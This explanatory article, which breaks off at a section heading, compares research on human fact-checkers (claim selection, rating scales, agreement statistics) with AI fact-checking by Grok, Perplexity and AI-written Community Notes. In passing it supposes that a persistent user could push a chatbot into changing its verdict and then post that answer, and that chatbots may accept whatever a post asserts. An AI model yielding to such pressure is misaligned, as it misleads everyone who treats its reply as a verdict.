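# What the record of human fact-checkers predicts for AI systems that judge contested claims

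## Fact-checkers, and the AI systems now doing their work

A fact-check is a published assessment, with evidence, of whether a specific public claim is accurate. Its conclusion, the verdict, may be given in words or as a point on a rating scale. Specialist outlets have published fact-checks since the early 2000s, mostly on statements by politicians and on posts that spread online. Since 2025, people have also been asking AI systems to check claims, in far greater numbers. These systems are built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have spent years measuring how often human fact-checkers agree, who trusts them and what their verdicts change. How much of that record will hold for AI systems is an open question, and depends on exactly what each system does.

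"Fact-checking" also has an older meaning. *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) distinguishes internal from external checking. In internal checking, the older kind, staff confirm the details in a magazine's own articles before publication. Time and The New Yorker set up the first departments for it in the 1920s, and by one estimate the big American newsweeklies of the 1980s employed one checker for every three or four correspondents. The public rarely heard of these checkers unless the process failed.

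External fact-checkers check other people's statements after they are published. They publicly back or contradict a named person, a confrontation that magazine checkers didn't face. They also have less power over the text, because they can only publish their findings and hope someone notices, whereas an internal checker who finds a mistake can get the author to change the sentence.

External fact-checking developed on the web. Snopes, a site about online rumours, opened in 1995, FactCheck.org in 2003, and both PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker column in 2007. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 11 such outlets in 2008 and 417 in 2023, in more than 100 countries (*Misinformation spreads, but fact-checking has leveled off*, 2023). Many of them are certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, the field's umbrella body.

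### From claim to verdict

PolitiFact, which began at a Florida newspaper, has published its procedure. Staff comb speeches, advertisements, interviews and social media for statements that they can verify and that readers might wonder about. They don't check opinions. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) puts the burden of proof on the person who made the claim, though the reporter tries to verify it either way. Under *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022), the reporter first asks the speaker for evidence, then looks for earlier fact-checks on the subject, whose sources still need independent confirmation. The reporter next searches the web, first as an ordinary reader would and then with varied terms and several search engines, and then checks campaign-finance records and newspaper archives, which a plain search may miss.

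The reporter consults experts next, and the checklist includes a good question for them: "Whom do you respect who might disagree with you?" The reporter also consults books and librarians, and finally asks what else there is to look at.

The reporter then writes the article and recommends a rating. After an edit, a panel of at least three editors decides. Lucas Graves, the media scholar, sat in on 25 of these meetings, and Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* summarises the observations: two of three panellists must agree, the editors usually reach unanimity, and most meetings last 10 to 15 minutes. A few ran for hours. In one case the editors had to replace a panellist who could not decide. PolitiFact publishes the result with a list of its sources, so that readers can judge the ruling for themselves. The research alone can take hours, a few days or longer, according to The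 Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia’s Truth-O-Meter work?*

Other outlets work similarly but differ in ways that can change a verdict. FactCheck.org usually drops a claim once it turns out to be true. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Post's column from 2011 to 2025, preferred not to consult subject experts and relied on his long experience covering Washington.

Fact-checkers can agree on the numbers in a claim and still struggle to rate it. In January 2012 President Obama told Congress that businesses had created more than three million jobs in 22 months, and more in the previous year than in any since 2005. *Tuning the Truth-O-Meter* (Adair, 2012) describes how PolitiFact rated the statement. A reporter had confirmed the numbers by early afternoon, hours before the speech, and the editors never doubted them. But about a year earlier PolitiFact had decided to treat such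 statements as having two parts, the figure and the suggestion that the speaker's policies had produced it, and economists kept telling its reporters that one executive has a fairly small effect on a large economy. The rating therefore depended on how strongly Obama implied that his policies had created the jobs. The editors got the text 20 minutes before the speech, and each of them switched between Half True and Mostly True at some point. They settled on Half True, then changed it to Mostly True the next day after many complaints from readers.

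### The rating scales

PolitiFact rates each claim on its six-point "Truth-O-Meter". The Washington Post's fact-checking column gave claims up to four Pinocchios, named after the puppet whose nose grew when he lied.

| Outlet | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| PolitiFact | Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
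| PolitiFact | Half True | Partly accurate, but short of important details or context |
| PolitiFact | Mostly False | Some truth in it, but silent on critical facts that would change the impression |
| PolitiFact | False | Not accurate |
| PolitiFact | Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |
| Washington Post | Geppetto checkmark | Wholly true (a rare award) |
| Washington Post | One Pinocchio | Selective or exaggerated, with no outright falsehood |
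| Washington Post | Two Pinocchios | Significant omissions or exaggerations, with or without a factual error |
| Washington Post | Three Pinocchios | Significant factual error or obvious contradiction |
| Washington Post | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |

Neither scale measures accuracy alone. PolitiFact's False and Pants on Fire both mean that a statement is wrong, but Pants on Fire means that it is also ridiculous. PolitiFact first meant that rating as a joke and kept it because readers liked it. The Post could give two Pinocchios to a politician who had made no factual error but had left a false impression. It could also raise the rating when a politician repeated a claim that fact-checkers had already debunked, so the same sentence might get two Pinocchios in March and three in June. Kessler reserved the right to withhold judgment when an issue was very complex or both sides had good arguments,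 but PolitiFact's six-point scale has no such option. Kessler took a buyout in July 2025, and Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reported that the Post had not named a successor.

FactCheck.org does not rate claims on a scale. Its co-founder Brooks Jackson argued that some statements are clearly true and others provably false, but that there is "no agreed method" for measuring how false the ones in between are. His example, quoted by Ballotpedia, was a senator's claim that a majority of Americans were conservative. In the poll behind the claim, 40 percent were conservative, which was more than were moderate or liberal but well short of a majority. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later Half True. FactCheck.org would have called it false and then explained what the senator got right. Adair, PolitiFact's founding editor, concedes that reducing a complex check to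 one rating is subjective, but defends ratings as a service to people who will not read a thousand words. Newer outlets seem to agree with Jackson. The Duke group found that only about a third of the fact-checkers that opened in 2021 used fixed ratings, compared with 80 to 90 percent in its earlier counts.

### When a verdict has consequences

Until the late 2010s, a fact-checker's verdict could do little except persuade, but then social media companies began to act on verdicts. Facebook and Twitter used algorithms to pick out articles that might be false and engaged outside fact-checkers to verify them (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). When one of Facebook's partners rated a post false, the company put a warning label on it and showed it to fewer people. Software could act on these short ratings, which gave them a use that long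 articles lacked. In January 2025, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would end the partnerships and adopt Community Notes, a system already used by X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrective notes and other users' ratings decide which ones appear. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote since that change, according to *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

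Facebook's programme shows the difference between an adviser, whose answer the reader may ignore, and an arbiter, whose verdict others treat as settling the dispute or as a trigger for action on the content. This difference matters even more for AI. The same PolitiFact article could be advice on PolitiFact's own site and a ruling inside Facebook's programme, where it led Facebook to cut a post's audience. The quality of the research was the same in both places, but a mistake did more harm on Facebook. A bad ruling misleads the people who believe it, as bad advice does, and it also penalises whoever wrote the post and keeps the post from readers who never learn that anyone ruled on it.

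### How AI took up the work

Most AI fact-checking so far consists of people asking a chatbot. On X, users who doubt a post can tag Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, which typically replies beneath the post within seconds. Perplexity, an AI search tool, has offered the same service there. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to the two bots to check a post between February and September 2025, or 7.6 percent of all messages to them. *Fact-check?* (2026) puts the figure from the same research at 1,555,275. Indicator reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X. Some people who type it are only mocking the poster, but there is clear demand for checks, mainly on politics, economics and current events, where human fact-checkers attract the most anger.

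In this role the chatbot is an adviser whose reply people can read or scroll past. *Fact-check?* cites an analysis of 169,137 exchanges in which Grok's answers often reached only small audiences. But an adviser can take on the other role if enough people defer to it. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 10 percent of Americans already used chatbots that way. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, thinks that chatbots could become the default source of factual answers within a decade, and expects contested questions to remain with journalists. The requests to Grok suggest that users take contested questions to chatbots too.

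AI also writes Community Notes. Since September 2025 X has let outside programs propose notes, which human raters judge as they do any others. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these programs, which they built with other engineers at X. It writes 52 percent of the notes that raters find helpful and that X therefore shows. They stress that users control what appears, not the company or an AI. Formally the program only proposes notes and the raters decide, but because it supplies more than half of the approved notes, it has a good deal of influence over what the raters can approve.

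Individuals can also run such writers. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes one in which several models sort requests about elections, look for evidence, draft notes and check one another's drafts. DiResta still approves each note before it goes to the raters.

In the newest arrangement, the AI does nearly the whole job. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an agent (an AI system that carries out a long task by itself) that checked 82 photographs from X overnight, unsupervised. Caulfield had first tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game as children in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber since about 2009. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf, though the Xbox edition did not go on sale in North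 America until June 2005. It traced a photograph of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 picture from a film set, in which he wore a black T-shirt and a checked skirt.

This is impressive work, and Caulfield predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a process of this kind. However, the evidence is one developer's reading of their own tool's output, with no error rate, and Caulfield says the checks still need human validation. Photographs are also a favourable test, since there is often an original to find. In the published examples, the agent uses search engines, archives and earlier fact-checks as a PolitiFact reporter does, but it doesn't call the speaker or interview an expert, and no panel debates the rating.

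### How far the human record is a guide

One reason to learn from human fact-checkers is that many of the claims they judge are ambiguous, and a faster or better-read checker does not make them less so. PolitiFact had Obama's figures right but still had to choose between two readings of what he meant. A language model that must label the same sentence faces the same choice. Caulfield's agent faced a smaller version of this problem with a post that included a picture of President Kennedy's back brace. The image was at least partly AI-generated, but Kennedy did wear a brace. The post also claimed that the brace caused his death, and a published review of his medical records describes its role in the shooting as disputed. The agent reported these points separately and gave no overall rating, much as FactCheck.org would have done.

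There is also no agreed set of correct verdicts. Graves and Amazeen note that studies of whether fact-checkers agree with each other have produced very different results, depending on which claims the researchers picked and how they matched up the rating scales. Some academic critics accuse fact-checkers of treating matters of interpretation as questions of fact. The same objection applies to chatbots, and it affects how they can be graded, because they are usually compared with the verdicts of human professionals.

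Fact-checkers also face political pressure. Politicians and members of the public regularly attack them, and Brazilian outlets went through a populist backlash in 2018. Adair first wanted to call PolitiFact "The Campaign Referee", but soon learned that people hate referees. People's choice of AI system already varies by party. In 2025, users who asked Grok for checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

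The record of human fact-checkers is a weaker guide to AI systems on speed and cost. A PolitiFact ruling takes at least four journalists, and the outlet needed 15 years to publish some 22,000 of them. X's own note-writing accounts drafted about 240,000 notes in June 2026, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. Raters found only about 3,600 of those helpful, and a note is much shorter than an article, but the gap is still very large. Much of what researchers know about human fact-checking concerns which few claims get checked and how late the checks arrive. An AI system that answers every request in seconds avoids many of these limits, but it may also answer before any evidence exists, while a reporter would still be waiting for a call back.

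Hundreds of separate outlets check claims, so when one makes a mistake, another can publish a different verdict. A single AI model answers everyone who uses it, so one fault can cause errors in thousands of replies on the same afternoon. The record of human fact-checkers contains many individual mistakes and some shared leanings, but little that resembles the same error spreading so widely at once.

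Finally, a chatbot takes follow-up questions. A reader who disagreed with PolitiFact could write to the reporter, and the letter might be published weeks later. A Grok user can object at once, ask for the source, or supply context that the first answer missed. That could correct the kind of misreading PolitiFact made in 2012. But a determined user could also push until the model changes its answer, then post the last answer as the verdict. Studies of published articles can't show which happens more often, because every reader of an article sees the same text.

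## Who chooses which claims get checked

Editors at fact-checking outlets decide which claims to check, and they turn down most of the claims they could take on. PolitiFact says it can't check every claim, so it picks "the most newsworthy and significant ones". Its staff consider whether a statement rests on a fact they can verify, whether it might leave a misleading impression, whether it is significant and more than a slip of the tongue, whether other people are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person who heard it would wonder if it was true.

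Other outlets use similar criteria but with different emphases. FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance and, according to Ballotpedia, mostly leaves out pundits, whom PolitiFact checks. The Washington Post's column relied heavily on reader suggestions. Check Your Fact says in *Our Methodology* that its targets include claims that are "extremely misleading or surprising."

These rules are reasonable for a newsroom with a handful of reporters, but they steer reporters towards false claims. Adair said in a 2009 interview that if PolitiFact's staff thought an official or talk-show host was wrong, they would check the statement. Two years later he told journalism students that "we are all journalists, we're not social scientists". A social scientist measuring how often politicians tell the truth would sample their statements at random, but few of the resulting articles would interest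 readers.

### Why a tally of ratings does not measure honesty

In 2011 the website Smart Politics reported that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones, and asked whether selection bias was the reason. R Street Institute's *Fact-Checking the Fact-Checking Industry* treats a 2013 study of PolitiFact's ratings as a vivid illustration of such bias. The numbers support neither that conclusion nor the one a Democrat could draw, that Republicans lie more.

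Suppose that two politicians each get one claim in ten wrong. The first makes outlandish errors, and editors are nine times as likely to check a false claim as a true one, so half of the first politician's ratings will be "false". The second makes duller errors, which editors are only three times as likely to check, so a quarter of the ratings will be "false". The first politician then looks twice as bad as the second, although both are wrong equally often. Correcting the tally would take a record of every claim that the editors passed over.

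In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticize how fact-checkers select claims as part of a broader attack on their methods. They also object to how fact-checkers count claims. A politician's statement may contain five assertions, some true and some false. If a fact-checker rates the whole statement Half True, readers may conclude that each assertion is half true. Splitting the statement doesn't always solve this, because some assertions mislead only in combination. Uscinski and Butler concede this, but argue that the right context for a political claim is politically disputed, so the choice to split or merge is subjective. They also object to verdicts on predictions, and to what they see as the assumption behind all these practices, that facts are never open to interpretation.

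How a fact-checker divides a statement into claims also changes the tally. A sentence with two accurate figures and one false one can count as one Half True, or as two Trues and a False. PolitiFact's policy is to look at the pieces and then rate the whole, as it did with Obama's claim about jobs. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) found that 279 of 858 randomly sampled fact-checks (33 percent) gave one rating to several claims. They judged that 92 of the fact-checks (11 percent) rated uncheckable statements, such as predictions and vague claims. They thought that PolitiFact did well overall, and that it could usually avoid merging claims by rewording what it rates. For example, if a politician compares the average salaries of politicians and teachers, and both figures are right but not comparable, the fact-checker can rate "the comparison" Half True without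 rating the figures.

In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), the communication scholar Michelle Amazeen replied to the critique by arguing that fact-checkers exist to inform people about particular public claims, not to establish who lies most. Amazeen also argued that Uscinski and Butler had been selective themselves, because they drew their examples from several outlets, some of which did not check facts regularly or consistently, and that they had not measured how common the bad practices were. Amazeen also presented a study that found high agreement among fact-checkers. Uscinski responded in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that shared political leanings could explain this agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

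Amazeen's reply defends individual fact-checks well, but it doesn't resolve the problem of generalizing from them. A hospital can diagnose every patient correctly, and its records will still overstate how ill the town is. People keep using fact-checkers' ratings as if they were representative, which is like using the hospital's records to judge the health of the town.

### Politicians whom nobody checks

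Most politicians have no fact-check ratings. Stencel, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, reviewed the work of 50 state and local fact-checking projects from January 2022 to that November's elections. The projects published 976 fact-checks covering more than 1,300 claims. They checked at least one statement by 19 of the 50 governors, 16 of the 100 senators and 33 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives. They also checked 47 of the 7,386 state legislators (0.6 percent) and seven of the mayors of more than 1,400 cities.

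National outlets filled some of the gaps, but half of the states, including Ohio, had no local project. In Ohio's 13th congressional district, one of the most closely fought in the country, advertisements accused the Democrat of taking money from Medicare to pay for illegal immigrants' health care, and the Republican of planning to slash Social Security. Voters had to work out for themselves whether any of it was true. The lack of local fact-checking may also affect what politicians are willing to say. Graves and Amazeen describe a field experiment in which researchers reminded some state legislators that a bad rating could damage their reputations, and those legislators became less likely to make claims that drew fact-checkers' attention. The reminder would have little effect on a legislator who knew the 0.6 percent figure.

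Local projects checked 28 claims by Kim Reynolds, the Republican governor of Iowa, more than by any other politician. Twenty of them came from two articles in which one Cedar Rapids newspaper went through two of her speeches. Across all the projects, 59 percent of the checked claims from political sources came from Republicans or conservatives. Republicans may have made more doubtful claims, run more of the states that had fact-checkers, or attracted more suspicion from journalists, and the count alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

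### Few verdicts of "true"

The claims that editors choose rarely turn out to be true. In *Fact-check?*, Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren cite an earlier count in which 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes's were rated True or Mostly True. They also analysed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network or its European counterpart. Only 8 percent were "true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of true verdicts was 1.1 percent. The overall share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024, partly because newer organisations joined the count.

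When an outlet drops a claim that proves true, as FactCheck.org usually does, it saves time for checking false ones. But readers who wrongly doubt the true claim will then find no article correcting them. Such mistaken doubt is common. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles that found people are worse at recognising true news than false news.

Wisconsin Watch differs sharply from the other newsrooms in the data. It publishes short yes-or-no answers to readers' questions, and 73.7 percent of its verdicts were "true". Its managing editor told Stencel and colleagues that eight of its ten most popular stories in November 2022 were these short checks.

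### When users choose the claims

Readers also choose what Grok checks, on a much larger scale. Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10 percent of the messages from January and February 2026 that asked Grok to check a post on X, in phrases such as "is this true", and got 47,899 queries. Removing posts that had since disappeared and posts that were themselves replies left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. They used the language model Claude to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people also sorted 100 of the answers by hand. They agreed with Claude on 96 to 97 percent of those that both had marked true or false, but less often on which answers were mixed.

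Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true. Claude classed about a quarter of the queries as taunts, jokes or something other than a request for a check. Excluding those raises the share judged true only to 53.2 percent. That share was between 49 and 59 percent in every topic, from religion to climate.

| Who gave the verdict | Who chose the claim | Share judged true |
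|---|---|---|
| 39 certified organisations | Mostly editors | 8% |
| PolitiFact | Editors | 11% (with Mostly True) |
| Snopes | Editors | 29% (with Mostly True) |
| Community Notes writers, on posts that users had asked Grok about | The writers | 27.3% of notes |
| Grok | Users with a question | 51.4% |
| Wisconsin Watch | Readers with a question | 73.7% |

The figures in the table count slightly different things, but that can't explain such a wide gap. Wisconsin Watch has human fact-checkers, so the high share of true verdicts comes from answering people's questions, not from using AI.

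Community Notes volunteers wrote notes on 15.6 percent of the posts that users had asked Grok about, and X displayed a note on only 3.3 percent. Grok's median answer took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

X's rules also prevent volunteers from publicly confirming that a post is accurate. Whoever writes a note must classify the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and X displays only notes with the first label. Wack and Warren audited the public source code in August 2026 and found that both rules that can promote a note to display skip notes that call a post "not misleading". This filter depends only on the label, so it also applies to AI-written notes. X introduced the restriction in 2022 because, it said, raters often found confirming notes unnecessary. But in that year's ratings, the objection "note not needed"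 accounted for 11.2 percent of the unfavourable ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4 percent for notes that called a post misleading. X promises in its documentation to allow confirming notes at some point.

Volunteers still wrote 2,981 notes confirming the questioned posts, for other volunteers to read. Raters marked these notes helpful 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for notes that called a post misleading. These plain averages don't show how many confirming notes X would display without the filter, because a note also needs support from people who usually disagree with each other.

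### How far to trust the 51.4 percent

The figure depends on Grok's verdicts being correct. To test them, Wack and Warren gave Perplexity 600 sampled cases without Grok's answers. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. When they counted every query separately and treated Perplexity's verdicts as correct, the share of true claims was 50.2 percent, plus or minus about four points.

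The agreement between Grok and Perplexity is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. If both tend to believe whatever a post asserts, they will agree on false posts and both be wrong. Suppose Grok accepts 90 percent of true posts and 30 percent of false ones. It would then call 51.4 percent of posts true when only about 36 percent were. In a smaller test by Renault and colleagues, professional fact-checkers agreed with Grok much less often than Perplexity did here. X was displaying notes on 152 of the posts that Grok had judged true, and more than half of those notes called the central claim false, so in those cases either Grok or the volunteers who wrote the notes were wrong. Even 36 percent would be several times the share of true verdicts that professional fact-checkers publish.

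### Whom users doubt

Leaving the choice to users therefore removes most of the editors' preference for falsehoods but adds the users' own preferences. Users mainly ask about popular posts. Half of the questioned posts had more than about 4,000 likes when Wack and Warren counted them, so a state legislator whom no newspaper checks probably doesn't get checked on X either. Grok's questioners also lean Republican, and they may not be asking out of curiosity. Graves and Amazeen cite research showing that people tend to share fact-checks to support their own beliefs or criticize the other side. Repeat users of Grok seem especially argumentative. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 18.6 percent of their prompts were attempts to challenge a view or win support for one, compared with 10.3 percent of prompts from one-time users.

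A tally of Grok's verdicts by party would thus measure honesty no better than a tally of PolitiFact's. If Republican users mostly question Democrats' posts, Democrats will collect more "false" verdicts than they would from a neutral sample, even if every verdict is accurate. This bias would also be harder to correct in Grok's case. PolitiFact publishes the five questions it uses to choose claims, so critics can dispute them, but nobody sets criteria for which posts Grok's users question.

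When editors overlook a claim, no reader gets a check, but a Grok user can ask about the claim and have an answer in a minute. The answer mainly helps the person who asked, since Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had 44 views.

An outlet with its own AI system could avoid both kinds of selection by checking every claim in a speech, which no newsroom has the staff to do routinely. That would answer Uscinski and Butler's complaint about selection, but not their complaint about splitting and merging claims. Grok gave a mixed verdict on a fifth of the posts it answered. When instructed to judge only the central claim of such posts and ignore side details, Perplexity changed the verdict from mixed to accurate on 100 of the 167 it could settle.

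## How often human fact-checkers agree

Researchers have no agreed set of correct verdicts, so the closest available test of fact-checkers' reliability is how often they give the same claim the same verdict. Estimates run from almost 100 percent down to levels that social scientists would reject in their own work. Graves and Amazeen noted that much of the spread comes from how researchers picked claims and counted verdicts.

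### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of claims on which two checkers reach the same verdict. It makes checkers look more reliable than they are when they give one verdict most of the time. Suppose two checkers rate the same 100 claims, each calls 80 of them false, and they agree on 84.

| | Checker B: false | Checker B: not false |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A: false | 72 | 8 |
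| Checker A: not false | 8 | 12 |

If both had handed out their 80 "false" verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on many claims. Both would have said "false" 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "not false" 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68 percent in all. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides what is left by the most that the checkers could have achieved beyond chance:

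kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50

So these two checkers got halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which sounds much less impressive than 84 percent.

The same 84 percent agreement can produce very different kappas. If each checker had called half of the claims false, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa 0.68. If each had called 92 percent false, chance agreement would be 85 percent and kappa slightly below zero, because the two would never have agreed that a claim was not false. The second case is close to real practice, since the certified organisations whose verdicts Wack and Warren collected rated only 8 percent of claims true.

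Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches as equally bad, so a claim rated False by one checker and Pants on Fire by another counts against them as much as a claim rated True by one and False by the other. Some researchers therefore report a correlation, which gives credit for near misses. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. But if one checker always rated claims exactly one grade more harshly than the other, their correlation could be perfect although they never gave the same rating.

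### When any inaccuracy counts as the same verdict

The highest agreement rates come from campaign advertising. In *Blind Spots*, Amazeen (2012) examined the 285 English-language television ads that ran during the 2008 presidential general election. FactCheck.org and PolitiFact both reviewed 21 of the ads, and 44 claims in those ads were assessed by both outlets. FactCheck.org has no rating scale, so Amazeen counted the outlets as agreeing if both accepted a claim as entirely true or both found something wrong with it. By that rule they agreed on 39 of the 44 claims (89 percent), finding fault with 38 and accepting one.

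On four of the other five claims, PolitiFact gave a rating and FactCheck.org considered the wording or evidence too unclear to settle the matter. Two concerned whether Sarah Palin, the Republican vice-presidential candidate, had made rape victims pay for forensic tests when she was mayor of Wasilla, Alaska. PolitiFact chose Half True because it found no record that Palin had supported the charges, but she had approved budgets that relied on the revenue.

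The only direct conflict was over an ad that said Palin "took on oil producers". PolitiFact rated the claim True in an article about one of Palin's speeches. FactCheck.org judged the claim as part of the ad, which contrasted Palin with Barack Obama, and called it misleading because Obama had taken on oil producers too.

Both outlets found fault with almost every claim, so correcting for chance matters a great deal. Excluding the four claims that FactCheck.org left open, the outlets agreed on 39 of 40. Chance alone would have produced about 37 agreements, so kappa is about 0.65. That figure depends on the one claim that both accepted. If PolitiFact had faulted it, percent agreement would have fallen from 97.5 to 95 and kappa to about zero. A sample with so few true claims can't show whether two fact-checkers would agree on which claims are true.

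When Amazeen instead counted PolitiFact's Mostly True as a match for FactCheck.org's "true", agreement fell to 77 percent, because PolitiFact had rated several claims Mostly True that FactCheck.org considered misleading or distorted. Brooks Jackson defended FactCheck.org's refusal to grade falsehoods by asking Amazeen how many false boasts about working one's way through college would equal one false charge that an opponent planned to cut Medicare.

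American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 53 claims from the 2008 campaign and 97 from 2012, and also includes the Washington Post's column. Every combination of the three outlets agreed at least 95 percent of the time. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, later asked Amazeen why the research on the two campaigns' ads had treated all degrees of inaccuracy alike. Amazeen answered that the outlets' scales did not match, and that One Pinocchio, for instance, did not consistently correspond to Mostly True. That is a good reason to merge the grades, but the resulting figure shows only that the outlets rarely disagreed about whether a claim had anything wrong with it. It does not show how often they agreed on whether a claim was a small exaggeration or an invention.

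### Disagreement in the middle of the scale

Agreement also depends on the subject. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared what PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post had published on climate change, racism and the national debt. The outlets agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined racism. Marietta and colleagues concluded that fact-checks were of limited use to citizens trying to decide which version of a disputed reality to believe. They compared whole subjects, though, so some of the apparent disagreement may have arisen because the outlets answered different questions. The pattern fits Uscinski's objection that Amazeen ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes. Measurements can mostly settle whether the climate is changing, but economists dispute the chain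 of causes by which a large debt affects a country.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact's and the Washington Post's ratings of individual statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both outlets. They agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the ambiguous range, around Half True and Mostly False. Lim suggests that this is partly because politicians are deliberately vague.

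The abstract of an earlier draft of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a kappa of 0.52 and said this was much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. The draft also said that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings". It led news sites to run headlines saying that even fact-checkers couldn't agree on what was true.

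Poynter went through the draft's tables and found no opposite ratings. Lim had first matched the two scales at five levels, then divided each into two halves. Like other researchers, Lim treated False and Pants on Fire as one category.

| Step | PolitiFact | Washington Post | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Geppetto checkmark | Accurate |
| 2 | Mostly True | One Pinocchio | Accurate |
| 3 | Half True | Two Pinocchios | Accurate |
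| 4 | Mostly False | Three Pinocchios | Inaccurate |
| 5 | False, Pants on Fire | Four Pinocchios | Inaccurate |

No statement had landed on step 1 at one outlet and on step 4 or 5 at the other. The "opposites" appeared only after the cut, which turned neighbouring ratings into contradictory ones. In four cases PolitiFact had said Mostly False and the Post had given two Pinocchios. In three more, PolitiFact had said Half True and the Post had given three. (The cut actually produced 15 such pairs, according to Poynter, and the number of shared statements varied between 65 and 71 within the draft.)

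The fact-checkers also objected to the study. Kessler, at the Post, said it failed to capture the "fuzzy line" between two and three Pinocchios. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, thought the matching was too rigid, since two Pinocchios could be equivalent to either Half True or Mostly False. Amazeen added that the draft had not yet been peer reviewed, but acknowledged that fact-checkers might be less consistent on other political messages than on ads.

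They were right that the draft exaggerated the conflicts by using the word "opposite". But their defence covers only adjacent ratings, which make up seven of the 15 pairs, the cases described above. The other eight pairs must have been two or three steps apart, which is a substantial disagreement on a five-step scale.

Merging grades therefore raised agreement in Amazeen's study and created conflicts in Lim's, because the two studies divided the scale at different points. Amazeen divided it near the top, where few of the checked claims were, so almost every pair of ratings ended up on the same side. Lim divided it in the middle, where the ambiguous claims were and the two outlets differed most.

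### Trump's statements, checked twice

A much larger set of statements comes from President Trump's first term, when the Post tried to list every false or misleading claim he made and ended up with 30,573. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, searched this list for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse during his presidency and found 77.4 percent of them. The overlap was far larger than Lim's one in ten, as expected when one outlet tries to catch everything.

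Across 109 statements rated by both PolitiFact and the Washington Post, PolitiFact's ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.45 with the number of Pinocchios the Post gave. Agreement was nearly perfect on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire and got steadily worse from there to Half True, where the number of Pinocchios looked almost random. Most mismatches were of one grade, and six were of two. In one of the wider mismatches, Trump had said that he had won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave the claim four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once won a personal award for giving away land in New York State on which he had failed to build a golf course.

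Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the outlets differ over how false a statement is but almost never over whether it is false. The Post's list is an awkward basis for the second claim because it contains only statements that earned two to four Pinocchios. A statement the Post checked and found acceptable is missing from the list, as is one it never checked. Statements that PolitiFact rated Half True were missing most often (35 percent, against about 20 percent for those with harsher ratings). One would expect this if the Post had found some of them acceptable, but it may also have found them too dull to check.

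To address this problem, the researchers ran two further tests. They searched the Post's list for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found one. They also took a random 100 of PolitiFact's checks of Trump and looked for the same statements at Snopes, which had checked eight, and FactCheck.org, which had checked 21. Neither outlet's ratings conflicted with PolitiFact's on whether a statement was true or false. These results make it unlikely that the outlets often contradict each other outright. They are weaker evidence about half-truths, since the random sample contained only five.

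The correlation of 0.45 probably understates how much the outlets agree, because the comparison left out every statement that either outlet considered basically true. Cutting off one end of a scale usually lowers a correlation. For example, height predicts basketball skill poorly among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall.

### Lee's 749 matched claims

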